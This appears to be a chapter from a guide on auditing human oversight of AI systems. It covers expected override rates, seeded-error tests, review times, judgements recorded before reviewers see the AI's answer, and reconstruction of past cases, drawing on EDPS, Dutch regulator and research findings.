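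Polish job centres show what happens when staff do not feel free to override an algorithm. From 2014 to 2019, they used one to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes heavy workloads, too little training, and local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a trainer told staff that the ministry would check any changes and that they would have to explain themselves. An auditor could not tell from the advisers' decisions alone why they rarely overrode the algorithm, and so should also read the training material and ask what happened to people who disagreed.

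### How many overrides to expect

An override rate means little until someone compares it with the AI's error rate. Suppose the invented team's colleagues review 1,000 summaries, of which 6% are wrong. They catch 80% of the errors and mistakenly reject 2% of the good summaries. The expected number of overrides is:

overrides = outputs × [error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate]

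The reviewers catch 48 of the 60 wrong summaries and reject about 19 of the 940 good ones, so the log should contain about 67 overrides.

If the log contains only 5 rejections, the reviewers caught at most 5 of the 60 errors, or about 8%, and fewer if any of those rejections were mistaken. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the count would usually fall between about 51 and 82 if errors occur independently. Uncertainty about the error rate doesn't explain the shortfall either. The team's sample of 100 summaries gave an interval of 2.8–12.5% for that rate. Even at 2.8%, there would be 28 errors, and the reviewers would have caught no more than 18% of them.

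The calculation is less useful for one person's work over a few days. A reviewer with the same catch rate and false rejection rate has a 25% chance of recording no overrides in 20 summaries and about a 3% chance in 50.

A reviewer may log the expected number of overrides and still review badly. Someone who rejected 67 summaries at random would match the expected figure but catch only about four of the 60 errors. A second person should therefore check how many of a sample of overrides corrected an error. In the original example, 48 of the 67 overrides (72%) did, compared with about 6% if the rejections were random.

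Managers who set a target for overrides encourage unnecessary ones. If they demand 67 in every 1,000 summaries, a reviewer can reach that number by rejecting good work or moving a few commas. The target also becomes too high when the assistant improves. At an error rate of 3%, the same careful reviewers would make about 43 overrides and would need about 24 more to meet the target. The team sets no target, and it records style changes separately from corrections.

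Overrides also can't show errors in cases that reviewers never see. If fraud software sends staff only the claims it flags, they can catch its false alarms but not the frauds it missed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggested mixing in random cases that the algorithm had not selected.

### When few overrides are a good sign

Five overrides in 1,000 may mean that the assistant is very good. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention is deficient, and organisations should not put it into use until they have dealt with the risks. If the error rate for summaries had fallen to 0.5%, 1,000 summaries would contain about five errors, and reviewers who caught four of them would be doing as well as before.

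This explanation also requires that reviewers hardly ever reject good work. If they rejected 2% of good summaries, they would override even a perfect assistant about 20 times.

Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process. This is fair only if the person has seen enough outputs. At an error rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 summaries has about a 61% chance of containing no errors.

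Reviewers may also have corrected errors without logging them. To tell these explanations apart, the team needs a random sample of outputs saved before anyone reviewed them, each linked to the version the team finally used. Someone who cannot see the reviewers' decisions checks both versions. In a sample of 200 summaries, the results would look roughly like this:

| Explanation for the five overrides | Errors in the 200 originals | Errors corrected in the final versions |
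|---|---|---|
| The assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time | About 1 | Probably that one |
| Reviewers correct errors but don't log them | About 12 | About 10 |
| Reviewers approve almost everything | About 12 | About 1 |

If the sample supports the first explanation, it vindicates the assistant but is almost no evidence about the reviewers. One error is too few to show whether the reviewers would notice if the assistant got worse, so the team would need to seed errors to find out.

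The final versions matter because reviewers can also introduce errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In the example with 67 overrides, review cuts the number of wrong summaries from 60 to 12. But if the reviewers introduced an error into each of the 19 good summaries they rejected, 31 would be wrong. The 12 missed errors could also be the most serious ones, so the team reports the catch rate by severity.

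### Catch rates on seeded errors

The team's test with 20 seeded errors was too small to measure the catch rate precisely, but even five would be enough to detect a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss all five about once in 3,000 tests.

Experiments in which an AI gives people wrong advice suggest which errors to plant. EDPS describes one in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms that came with AI-generated ratings. Their accuracy fell significantly when the rating was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. The team should therefore test senior staff as well as new staff, and attach a persuasive explanation to some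 of the planted errors.

EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's research service of how 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. The researchers used one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An office that plants only errors that would cost it money could miss this problem, so the team plants drafts that wrongly refuse a refund as well as drafts that wrongly grant one.

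These experiments show that professional reviewers can fail, but they do not supply a catch rate for checking invoices or summaries.

Reviewers who expect a test will read more carefully than usual. If the planted errors always arrive on the first Monday of the quarter, or always consist of a changed number, they will learn the pattern. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly. The team also compares how often reviewers override genuine outputs in weeks with and without planted errors. If reviewers override 6.5% of genuine summaries in test weeks and 2% in other weeks, with a similar mix of documents, the catch rate from the tests overstates the rate in ordinary work.

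Tests can also discourage the behaviour they are meant to measure. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warned that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The team uses poor results to change training and workloads, and tells reviewers so in advance.

### Review time against reading time

The event log may show when a reviewer opened an output and when they approved it. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read a 200-word summary and the 1,000-word document behind it. If a typical approval took 20 seconds, the reviewer had time to read about 80 words, less than half of the summary.

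An auditor can make a rougher check using workloads. A person who approves 300 summaries in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, performance targets emphasized the number of notices over their accuracy. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, according to the EDPS.

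Ghanem predicts that, when volumes are high, checking a sample of actions afterwards will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one. This is still a hypothesis, which Ghanem proposes to test by experiment. But the arithmetic is simple. Someone who can't properly read 300 summaries in an eight-hour day could read 96, spending five minutes on each.

A short review can still be thorough. A colleague can compare one invoice total with the original in a few seconds, and an expert may know which two clauses of a contract to read. A long review may only mean that the reviewer left the document open while away, and reviewers who know they are being timed can do this deliberately. The team therefore treats a very short review as a reason to look further, and checks whether the reviewer opened the source document and whether fast reviews catch fewer seeded errors than slow ones.

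A quick approval may also rest on another check, such as automated tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise AI agents that write code. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The note "reviewed, tests passed" may therefore mean only that a program ran the tests. An auditor would need to know whether anyone had considered which faults the tests could detect. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere.

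### Judgements recorded before the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may adopt it without noticing. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. For an invoice, a colleague types in the total from the original before the screen shows the assistant's figure. The first entry shows that the colleague reached their own answer.

The team can also use this method to measure how much the assistant's answer influences colleagues. Suppose the team randomly splits 600 invoices into two groups of 300. Colleagues disagree with the assistant on nine invoices when they enter the total before seeing its answer, and on two when they see the answer first. The difference would suggest that seeing the answer first makes colleagues less likely to disagree, but the numbers are small, so the team should repeat the test.

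Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output takes almost as long as doing the task by hand, so it suits a sample better than the whole workload. The Dutch Data Protection Authority proposed asking reviewers to make several decisions this way and comparing them with the algorithm's. The method works best where there is one correct value. For a contract summary, the reviewer can list the essential points before opening the assistant's version, but a draft reply has no single right wording to compare against.

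Reviewers can defeat the test by looking at the assistant's answer in another window, or by typing any figure and then changing it to match the assistant's. The log should keep the first entry and every later change. If a reviewer's first entry is often "0", followed seconds later by the assistant's figure, the record contains no independent judgement.

### Reconstructing one past case

Another test is to choose a decision and check whether the records show how people reached it. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* describes a regular exercise in which staff reconstruct one recent case within a fixed time. It suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, though the limit depends on the risk. Like any entry used as evidence, the file should include the system version and its standing instructions. It should also show where the key information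 came from, who was responsible, and why people made any important changes afterwards.

The invented team asks its outside accountant to pick a case from the event log, because a team that chooses its own will be tempted to choose a tidy one. The accountant picks an invoice from September. The team finds the original, the extracted total and the name of the colleague who approved it. But someone has since overwritten the assistant's standing instructions, so nobody can tell whether the assistant was told to extract the total with or without tax. The Regulatory Review treats a failure like this as a gap to repair and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing.

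The accountant then repeats the colleague's check with the same material and writes down a conclusion before looking at the colleague's. Auditors call this reperformance, and the PCAOB gives it as an example of how to test a manager's review. It can expose a failed check even when the file is complete.

One case cannot show how often oversight works. Even if the accountant picked ten cases at random and the team reconstructed all of them, the records could still be inadequate in up to 26% of cases, at 95% confidence.

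A good file may also have been written the night before the audit. Suppose 40 entries describe reviews spread over a week, but the software created them all within 15 minutes the night before the accountant's visit. Someone wrote them afterwards, perhaps from memory. A late entry may still be true, since a colleague may have kept notes on paper. The team therefore allows late entries but labels them, and the software records when each one was made. The code that the software emails to the accountant every Friday shows which entries existed by then. Identical reasons in very different cases are another warning sign.

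Even an entry made on time can be fabricated. A reviewer could ask an AI to write a plausible reason for approving a summary and paste it in within seconds. The auditor can check whether the reviewer opened the source document and whether the reason mentions facts found only there. But an AI with access to the document can supply those facts, so a well-written reason is weaker evidence than the share of seeded errors the reviewer catches.
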